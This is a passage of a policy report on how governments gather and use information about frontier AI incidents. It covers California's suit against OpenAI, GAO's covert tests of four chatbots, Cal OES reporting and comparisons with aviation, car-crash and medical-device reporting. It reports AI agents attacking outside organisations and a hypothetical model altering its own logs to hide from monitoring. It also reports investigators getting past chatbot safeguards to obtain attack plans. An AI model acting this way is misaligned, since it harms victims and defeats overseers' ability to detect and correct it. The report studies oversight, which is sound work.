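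OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded by pointing to the technical report, an independent report that OpenAI had commissioned, and the company's notices to affected organisations. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. The company also complained that the state had singled it out for an industry-wide problem. That complaint may well be fair, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls.

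Both claims rest on general law, so the state did not need to show that OpenAI had missed a reporting deadline. One claim depends partly on OpenAI's assurances about safety, which could lead other developers to promise less. SB 53 limits how little the largest developers can say, because it requires them to publish a safety framework.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta wants payment for OpenAI's violations and a court order making the company test and develop its models safely. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so counting each of the 80 incidents as one violation would bring the total to at most $200,000. The state will probably argue that each misleading statement, or each consumer who saw one, is a separate violation. Even so, the order would matter more to OpenAI than the penalty, and the discovery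 stage of the lawsuit might too.

Bonta's office still does not seem confident that it knows the extent of the problem. On the day it sued, it said the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The attorney general has already used a subpoena and a lawsuit, but he is still hoping an insider will volunteer information.

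### What the subpoena added

By 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, OpenAI had named its models as the attackers and published a technical report, and outside researchers had published their own findings. All of these disclosures were voluntary. In September, OpenAI also published rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour, promising to favour transparency even when it was unsure that an incident was significant.

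The subpoena seems to have added much less. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site CyberScoop, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the state, the messages gave only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. If that is accurate, the subpoena had, after about two months, given the state little that OpenAI had not already told someone else.

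This is one side's account, written to persuade a judge. Two months is also a short time for a large document request, and companies often hand over public material first because it needs no legal review. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to redact documents that may reveal unrepaired weaknesses in other organisations' systems. But that doesn't explain why it would leave the state's detailed questions unanswered, if it did.

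Legal pressure may also have improved the voluntary disclosures. The August reports came about three weeks after the 15 attorneys general wrote, and a company that expects subpoenas has a reason to publish its own account first. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much it would have published without that pressure.

Voluntary disclosure was clearly faster in this case. Because the company cannot choose the subject and must search for even embarrassing documents, a subpoena should produce more complete information, but it has not yet done so for California.

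### Binding requests from Brussels and the Federal Trade Commission

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and any further information needed to check compliance, and it doesn't have to go to court first. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It issued binding requests in August 2026, the month its power to fine these providers took effect.

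A provider that ignores a request, or intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious incident. That risk should make providers' denials more believable. OpenAI risked little more than embarrassment with its denial about credentials in the Medicare email, but a careless denial in answer to an Article 91 request could cost it hundreds of millions of euros.

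If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Outsiders will probably learn little until the Commission announces a decision, because its staff must protect trade secrets.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating AI developers, has two main ways to demand information. In an investigation of suspected violations, it can serve a *civil investigative demand*, which is similar to a subpoena. It can also order companies to answer detailed questions for an industry-wide study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used Section 6(b) to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children.

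Section 6(b) lets the FTC ask every company similar questions and compare the answers. A state suing one developer has no such comparison, which is partly why OpenAI can complain of being singled out. But the FTC's findings can take years to reach anyone else. It sent Section 6(b) orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff published their findings in September 2024, almost four years later. A frontier developer might replace its models several times in that period. FTC investigations are also normally confidential, so Congress may have to wait for a lawsuit or a settlement to learn what the current one has found.

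### Four chatbots tested in secret

An authority can test a product itself without needing answers from the company, at least if the product is on sale. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to find out how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or damage the economy.

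GAO's earlier work on generative AI had relied more on information from the developers. For a 2024 review, it interviewed eight companies about their safeguards, and they acknowledged that their models could be vulnerable to attack, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*. This time, the investigators used the products without telling the developers.

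GAO investigators chose four AI platforms using survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators assembled the attack plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They checked the results through research, site visits and interviews with experts.

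GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms provided information that could help an attacker, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards on all four, such as refusals, deleted answers or suspended accounts, but got round them with common techniques. GAO judged the plans "largely viable", though they had flaws. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event.

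The developers raised several objections, some of them strong:

- *The models were out of date.* Google and OpenAI both said that GAO had tested earlier versions. OpenAI ran the requests behind 325 responses again on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company has verified this.
- *There was no baseline.* Anthropic pointed out that GAO had not measured how far an attacker would get without a chatbot. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the study's scope.
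- *The contributions were mixed.* OpenAI complained that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from what the investigators had added.
- *The accounts were unusual.* SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it treats paid American accounts like GAO's as a lower risk than free or foreign ones.

The most serious limitation is that GAO had no baseline of people attempting the same task unaided. GAO wrote that most of the details were already on the internet, and that the chatbots turned them into plans within hours when this "could have taken weeks or months". Without the baseline, that comparison is only an estimate. GAO also conceded to Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results could not rank the platforms.

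The age of the models is less damaging to GAO's conclusion. GAO published the results on 18 November, at least five months after the tests, so they may not describe the chatbots people now use, but they do show what was available to the public in the spring, when the safeguards were supposed to work. GAO could have answered the objection by rerunning the prompts on current versions shortly before publication, as OpenAI did for its own product.

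A low failure rate would not be very reassuring either. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), OpenAI thought three of the responses fell short of its policies. Three out of 325 is about 0.9%. But if each request has an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 300 requests has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real requests are not independent, because a user learns from each refusal, and this learning probably helps an attacker.

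The tests also showed a little of how the companies respond to a suspicious user. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO could not tell whether they had done so for safety or by mistake, which an investigator with a subpoena could have asked them.

GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it 33 days later. It generally lets the member of Congress who requested a report delay publication by up to 30 days, which may explain most of that wait. FedScoop notes that GAO made no recommendations, because it normally addresses those to government agencies and had examined private products. That left the next step to Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. She announced that one of its first hearings would cover AI's risks to homeland security and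 critical infrastructure. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes her as promising that the committee would also prioritize legislation.

A government usually needs the developer's cooperation to get information about an unreleased model, and the government decides what the public hears. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department removed the details of its testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft from its website within a week of announcing them, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

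GAO withheld its prompts and methods from the public, and did not say which platform had produced which plan, so that nobody could copy the experiment. Withholding these details was sensible but made the findings harder to use. Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the results and asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them and improve its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* and CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). *Investigative Operations*, GAO's 2007 account of its earlier covert tests of federal agencies and other bodies, describes briefing the people it had tested and suggesting remedies. A private briefing for each developer, with the full prompts and answers, would let the company fix the weakness without giving attackers instructions.

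## What agencies do with the reports they receive

An agency that receives a compulsory report starts with what the company chose to write. Staff then have to check the account, judge its urgency, request missing information and find someone with the power to act. In California, this work falls to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes.

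### A report's route through Cal OES

Suppose a developer discovers that a model doing routine work inside the company has been altering its own activity logs to hide from the monitoring system. The developer accepts that this materially increases catastrophic risk, so it files a report under SB 53's deception clause.

Cal OES receives reports through a secure portal. Its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites developers and members of the public to submit them confidentially. The statute, as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires the portal to collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

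Those four answers leave out the model's version, who was affected and the date the developer discovered the incident. Without that date, staff cannot check whether the developer met the 15-day deadline, which starts at discovery. The four items are a minimum, so Cal OES could ask for these details without a new law.

Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. The reporting section of the law sets no deadline for this review and no severity scale, and it gives the office no power to demand logs or question engineers. If a developer's short and plain statement lacks detail, staff can ask for more, but the developer doesn't have to provide it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for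 years.

A sensible order would start with cases where quick action can still prevent harm. A stolen password that still works, or a victim who does not yet know about the incident, is more urgent than a worse event that is already over. In the example, the model may still be altering its logs while the report is in the queue, so the office should first ask whether the developer has switched the model off.

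Cal OES cannot fine anyone, and only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, so Cal OES acts mainly by passing reports on. Either Cal OES or the attorney general may send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but neither has to. Before sending one, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity.

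This may change. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for proposals to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*, 2026). The recommendations he released on 18 November would widen incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). An official with that power would need to confirm a report within hours, which would be difficult with only four answers and an optional amendment.

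Cal OES gives no count of reports on its page, so outsiders have little idea how many the portal has received. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for a report when the law passed. An almost empty portal could therefore mean that companies are ignoring the law, or that they have had nothing the law requires them to report.

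### What legislators can learn from the annual summary

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. An earlier draft of SB 53, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required the attorney general to publish a summary of both incident and whistleblower reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that notifying the state does not mean the public is told. The Cal OES report may be the only sign most people see that an incident was reported.

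The summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. It will omit any tip from the public that nobody opened. It will presumably also omit events that officials judge to be below the threshold, as they did the Hugging Face attack.

With so few companies reporting, the totals will also be hard to interpret. Suppose that four reportable incidents happen in a year, and that each has a 25% chance of being detected, classified as reportable and reported. Cal OES would receive no reports in 32% of such years (0.75⁴). A legislator who sees a total of zero therefore cannot tell whether no incidents happened or some went unreported.

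Trends in the summary are also hard to interpret, because a doubling from two incidents one year to four the next could be chance. If six incidents fall at random across two equally dangerous years, at least four of them land in the second year 34% of the time.

Anonymity is also difficult when there are few reports. If only two developers have reported, each can subtract its own cases from the total and learn how many the other had. Anyone who follows the news could match a description such as "an intrusion at another company in July" to a name. Cal OES may therefore describe incidents so vaguely that legislators cannot tell whether one company accounts for all of them.

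Legislators can still learn that reports are arriving, roughly what kinds of failure they describe, and whether most come from internal use. They would learn much more if Cal OES added figures about its own work, such as:

- how many reports came from developers and how many from the public
- how many it judged to be below the threshold
- the typical number of days from event to discovery, and from discovery to report
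- how often it asked for more detail, and how often it referred a case to another agency.

None of this would reveal a trade secret. A committee can also ask Cal OES for the reports themselves, since the law allows the agency to send them to the Legislature.

### The AI Office in Brussels

The EU's AI Office can obtain considerably more information about a reported incident than Cal OES can. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must update its first report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and deliver a final report within 60 days after that. If the account still seems to lack detail, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face attack, the European Commission can demand documents or open an investigation, powers that Cal OES lacks.

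| Stage | Cal OES | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Must review developers' reports; no deadline | Judges whether the account is sufficient; no deadline |
| More detail | Developer may amend its report | Regular updates from signatories of the Code; binding requests to any provider |
| Referral | Allowed, at the office's discretion | Shares the work with national authorities |
| Action | The attorney general can sue | The Commission can investigate and fine |
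| Regular summary | Every year from 2027 | None required |

The EU's AI Act protects the confidentiality of what companies submit and does not require the AI Office to publish a yearly count of serious incidents. Members of the European Parliament may therefore hear about a major investigation but not about the reports that led to no further action.

The EU AI Act sets one deadline for agencies. Once Article 73 takes effect for high-risk systems, the national authority that receives a report will have seven days to take appropriate measures. Most reporting laws set deadlines only for companies, so an agency can leave a report unaddressed for months without breaking any rule.

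### How 24 countries score

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of advanced AI. Researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, then used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on 22 indicators. The comparison covers laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026 and official actions taken after the start of 2024.

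Only six countries reached the top two tiers for incident reporting, compared with sixteen for monitoring risks. The second tier for incident reporting requires an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published official record of the "receipt, handling or reporting" of a specific AI incident. The top tier also requires arrangements for sharing information, and either coverage of near misses or an official response to a case in a public database.

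At least six governments have published something about a case they dealt with. But the "or" makes this an easy test, because a single notice about one incident is enough, even if it does not show when a report arrived or what the agency did next. None of the questions covers whether a country regularly publishes how many reports it received and how it dealt with them, information a legislator would need to judge the agency.

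The figure of six could also be too low or too high. The researchers put a country that publishes records but imposes no legal duty in a lower tier, so more than six may publish records. But they count EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, and they accept state rules, so California's portal and reporting duty could meet two of the three conditions for the United States. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched.

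The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing. China is one of the countries the study assesses, and its contributors include Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The published criteria make the study's judgements easier to check, and it gives no overall ranking. Its finding that incident reporting lags behind monitoring fits what Schwab and colleagues found in the laws of twenty other jurisdictions.

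### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Agencies in older fields have decades of experience with these problems. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

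The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a reporting programme, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA therefore took over the receiving end in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now gets roughly 100,000 reports a year, and handles them in this order:

1. *Screening.* At least two analysts read each report and look for hazards that need immediate attention.
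2. *Warning.* If they find one, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA cannot order a repair.
3. *Questions.* An analyst may telephone the reporter for more detail.
4. *Removing the name.* NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can keep it as proof of having reported. From then on, nobody can call back.
5. *Publication.* Many of the anonymous accounts go into a public database.

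Pilots get limited immunity in return for reporting. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with names attached.

Much of this would work for frontier AI. A neutral body could screen reports and warn every developer about a flaw that one of them had found, whereas United's warning did not reach TWA. The government could also limit leniency to companies that report promptly and whose violations were not deliberate.

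Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. A report about a misread approach could come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of developers could have filed an account of 700 agents attacking a software company. Immunity would also protect a developer less than it protects a pilot. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA controls, while a developer also fears lawsuits from victims, which no agency receiving the reports can waive. And because the system is voluntary, the number of reports depends on how willing pilots are to file them and doesn't measure how often things go wrong.

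### Car crashes, late reports and missing narratives

In 2021, America's road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. Companies at first had one day to report the most serious crashes, but NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in June 2025. They report many of the milder crashes monthly.

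The trigger for crash reports is easy to apply. A company must report a qualifying crash if the driving automation system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the system was to blame. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer has to decide whether catastrophic risk has "materially" increased. A duty to report any unauthorised action by an AI on an outside system would be as easy to apply as the crash rule, and could also let companies report before the cause is known.

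Companies that are better at detecting crashes can look more dangerous because they report more of them. In the first figures NHTSA published, Tesla had reported 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, or 70%. But Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of crashes mainly from customers. The figures also did not account for how many miles each company's cars had driven with the system on.

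In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes, even though it collects crash data automatically. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA could check the dates because companies must state on its form when they received notice of the crash. SB 53's four required items do not include the date the company learned of the incident.

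NHTSA publishes the company's name and the basic facts of each crash, but the company can ask it to withhold the narrative, the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. For years Tesla had nearly all its narratives withheld, so the public could count its crashes but not find out what the cars had done. Waymo, by contrast, let people read most of its narratives.

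Even a broad reporting trigger misses some incidents. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The order would not necessarily have covered these cases, because blocking an ambulance is not a crash. California has since passed a law that expands reporting and requires companies to notify local governments during system-wide failures. Most of the law takes effect in July 2028.

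Unlike most AI incidents, car crashes have witnesses who can contradict a company's report, such as police officers, hospital staff, tow-truck drivers and the people in the other car. When an AI agent reads files on somebody else's server, the only people who could contradict the developer may not know that anything happened.

### What Cruise left out

A company can also file a report on time and still mislead the agency. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

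Cruise met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise had meant to let the video show it, but connection problems interfered with the playback, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, although Cruise insisted it had shown the department everything.

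Cruise later paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. The penalties totalled about $2.1 million, far less than losing its permits cost the company. NHTSA also required Cruise to submit additional reports on its fleet, mileage and software for at least two years, and the agreement with federal prosecutors included a safety compliance programme. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

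Cruise's first account of the collision to NHTSA could be accurate in every sentence and still omit the worst part. A portal that asks for a "short and plain statement" makes the same kind of omission easy. Specific questions would make it harder, such as what the system did after the first contact and whether the company has recordings or logs it has not supplied. A company could still answer these falsely, but it could no longer attribute the omission to a bad connection.

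The suspension of its permit hurt Cruise more than any other penalty, but frontier AI has no equivalent, because a developer in California does not need a permit to train or run a model. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is roughly the same size as the penalties Cruise could easily have afforded. The shutdown power in the November recommendations would be closer to a permit suspension, but it is meant for emergencies, not for punishing a misleading report.

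### Incomplete reports on AI medical devices

Medical device manufacturers in the United States must normally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. The FDA therefore receives mandatory reports of near misses as well as actual harm, and far more reports than any AI agency is likely to receive.

Agencies can receive many reports and still not learn whether AI contributed to the problems described. For *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) could be related to the AI and that another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. An official who counted only the 108 could miss more than half of the problems that involve AI, or none of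 them, depending on how many of the 148 involved AI.

*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found fewer than 1,000 reports for more than 800 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and nearly all of the reports concerned a handful of devices. The other devices may be very safe. Doctors may also not recognise a wrong answer from software as a device failure, though they would recognise a broken pump as one.

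Late reports are also common. *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than four million reports from late 2019 to the end of 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% within 30 days of learning of the event and about 9% after more than six months. Roughly 15% of reports had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late. The study covers all kinds of medical devices, and the rates for AI devices may differ.

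An AI agency can avoid some incomplete reports by rejecting forms that lack a date or a model version. Whether the AI caused the harm is harder to determine, and for frontier models this may require logs and a second run of the same task. The FDA also has help that Cal OES lacks, because hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries separately and doctors can examine the patient.

### Confidentiality or publication

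NASA publishes accounts of what happened without identifying who reported it. NHTSA names the company involved but often leaves out what happened. California will publish only totals, with no company names or descriptions of individual incidents.

The argument for confidentiality is that people disclose more when they are less afraid of the consequences. It is most convincing for voluntary reports, since a pilot who fears exposure can stay silent. When the law requires a company to report, confidentiality probably affects how candid the report is more than whether the company files it. The details that a safety agency most needs, such as how an AI agent evaded a monitor, could also help an attacker or a plaintiff.

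One reason to publish reports is that outsiders can then check the agency's work. An annual total would not show whether Cal OES had misjudged a report, forgotten to refer it or accepted a weak explanation. Researchers could study the dates missing from FDA reports only because the FDA publishes those reports. Publication also lets victims and competitors correct a company's account, which is valuable when the agency cannot demand logs.

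NASA's compromise will not work well for frontier AI, since an account of the incident can identify the company even without its name. It may work better to delay publication. An agency could keep a report confidential until the developer has fixed the weakness and told those affected, then publish it with the company's name but without the technical steps. Six months would usually allow enough time for the fix while the report is still useful to legislators.

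Someone outside Cal OES still needs to read the reports that are too sensitive to publish. The California State Auditor can examine confidential agency records, so it could sample these reports each year and check how quickly Cal OES reviewed them, whether it asked the obvious questions and where it sent the reports. The auditor could publish its findings on Cal OES without publishing the reports. Developers would lose almost no privacy, and legislators would learn whether anyone is reading the reports.

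### Sharing between agencies and between states

The Cruise case came to light partly because two agencies compared what they had heard. The same could happen with frontier AI, because starting in 2027 a developer covered by the laws of California, New York and Illinois will have to report the same event to three offices. If one report mentions a victim and another does not, officials have a reason to ask questions. SB 53 permits Cal OES to share reports with state agencies and the federal government, but it does not specifically mention other states or require the office to compare reports.

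An agency that shares a report also loses control over whether it becomes public. California's exemption from public records requests does not bind a federal agency, which would have to rely on federal exemptions to withhold the report. This gives officials a reason not to share reports. They could reduce the risk of disclosure by sharing a short notice with the date, the developer and the type of incident, and providing details only if the receiving agency asks for them.

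Sharing is rarer between countries. In the World Internet Conference's study, seven of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers for exchanging risk information across borders. All seven had taken part in a multinational emergency exercise involving AI. But a country could reach the second tier by jointly issuing guidance with other countries, even if it had no agreement to share information.

The need is greatest between governments that distrust each other. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". For four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI had not traced it to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese bank or ministry, officials in Beijing might have spent those days deciding how to retaliate.

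On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. Its most valuable message might be that an American company's test has escaped and is not an attack, with a list of addresses to block. A government could send that within an hour without revealing how the model works.

A communication channel is useful only if the recipient responds. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Agreements made after a disaster have sometimes gone further and required countries to report accidents. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after Chernobyl, obliges a country to notify any other country the radiation may reach and to give the time, place and nature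 of the accident.

Countries can measure radiation from an accident abroad, which is how Sweden detected Chernobyl before Moscow announced it. They have no comparable way to detect an AI agent that leaves few traces, so they depend for information on the developer's government, which in turn depends on the developer. Even Australia, a close US ally, heard about the Medicare breach from OpenAI, not from the US government.

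## How incident information reaches legislators and what they do with it

Legislators learn about AI incidents from witnesses, voters, staff, auditors, experts and companies, as well as from agencies' yearly summaries, which so far have been one of the least informative sources. Different people control what information reaches legislators through each source.

### Who chooses what legislators hear

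| Route | Who chooses what gets through | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Committee hearing | The chair, who picks the subject and most witnesses | The Senate hearing on rogue agents |
| Constituents | People who write or call, and the staff who decide which messages a member sees | Parents asking for a law on chatbots |
| Staff | The aides who read long documents and summarise them | The California Assembly's analyses of SB 53 |
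| Research and audit offices | The member who asks for the work, and the office, which picks the method | The chatbot tests that GAO ran for Senator Hassan |
| Commissioned expert report | Whoever orders it and picks its authors | The California report on frontier AI |
| Agency report | The officials who write it, within limits set by law | The summary due from Cal OES in 2027 |
| Private briefing | The company | OpenAI's meetings with members of Congress |

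In the US Congress, a committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing, though the minority party can usually invite a witness or two. The political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023). They found that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. Their data cover hearings on all subjects and end before ChatGPT's release, so they provide little information about who testifies on AI.

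Ten witnesses testified at two US Senate hearings, one on chatbots in September 2025 and one on rogue agents a year later. They were three parents, a child-safety advocate, a psychologist, three people from AI safety organisations, a law professor and an executive from an industrial cybersecurity firm. None worked for an AI developer. This is a very small sample, and it mostly reflects the choices of Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired both hearings.

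Counting witnesses would also miss most of what developers tell Congress. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. Private meetings leave no transcript, so researchers and victims cannot correct what a company tells a member. Some companies also supply legislative text, as Anthropic has done with a draft bill.

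Members of Congress can ask their own experts to check a company's account, but they have fewer experts than they once did. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. It still has the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, but neither automatically receives AI incident reports.

### Why some events get attention

John Kingdon interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone needs them. The political stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organised groups. A subject has its best chance of reaching the government's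 agenda when all three come together. Kingdon called these moments *policy windows*. They close quickly, so a proposal has to be ready.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a *focusing event* as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is a good example. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, and it passed a law the year after the spill. But many disasters change little. Birkland found that earthquakes produced more sustained policy work than hurricanes, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for action on earthquakes.

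In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy stays the same for long periods and then changes abruptly. They argued that a small circle of specialists usually controls a subject and describes it in favourable terms. Such a circle controlled American nuclear power policy until critics recast the technology as a danger and took their case to courts, states and other committees. Attention then grew rapidly. Because legislators can deal with only a few subjects at once, they underreact to a problem for years and then may overreact.

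The Medicare breach fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, because the public learned of it well after OpenAI and the government did. The Hugging Face attack fits much better, because its victim announced it within days.

### The parents' testimony

On 16 September 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia, whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT and a Character.AI chatbot, respectively. A third parent, testifying as Jane Doe, described serious harm to her son. The parents had sued the companies and had some of the conversations, so they could tell the senators what the chatbots had written. Raine said ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as his son had.

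Garcia's son died in February 2024, almost 19 months before the hearing. Raine's son died in April 2025, and his parents sued in late August, three weeks before the hearing. The hearing's timing fits the lawsuits and press coverage, including the Reuters story on Meta's chatbot rules, much better than it fits the deaths. No agency had sent the subcommittee an incident report.

Bills followed quickly. On 29 September, Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring product liability claims over defective AI systems. On 28 October, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. Neither bill centres on incident reporting, so Congress would learn little from them about how often such harm occurs.

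Kingdon's streams explain the speed rather well. The parents made the problem hard to ignore, members of both parties wanted to protect children, and years of debate about social media had already produced proposals for age checks and liability. But Kingdon was explaining how subjects reach the agenda, and few subjects that reach it lead to a law. About 2% of the bills introduced in a recent Congress became law. AP mentions neither bill in its December 2026 survey of federal AI proposals, and Congress seems to have passed neither.

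On 13 October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Garcia had campaigned for the bill, but its author had introduced it in January, long before the Senate hearing. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots the same day he signed SB 243.

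The testimony probably also changed what companies did. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers on the day of the hearing, and about six weeks later published its first estimate of how many users showed signs of a mental health emergency. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the hearing, since OpenAI was under similar pressure from the lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry.

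### California's expert report and SB 53

California enacted SB 53 without a disaster to prompt it. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener, partly because he thought it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked academic and policy leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to prepare a report.

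Bommasani and colleagues published that report on 17 June 2025. They took no position on any bill but argued that history, simulations and adversarial testing all count as evidence. A legislature that accepts this can act before anyone has died. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, in the Legislature, and he amended it on 8 July, three weeks after the report.

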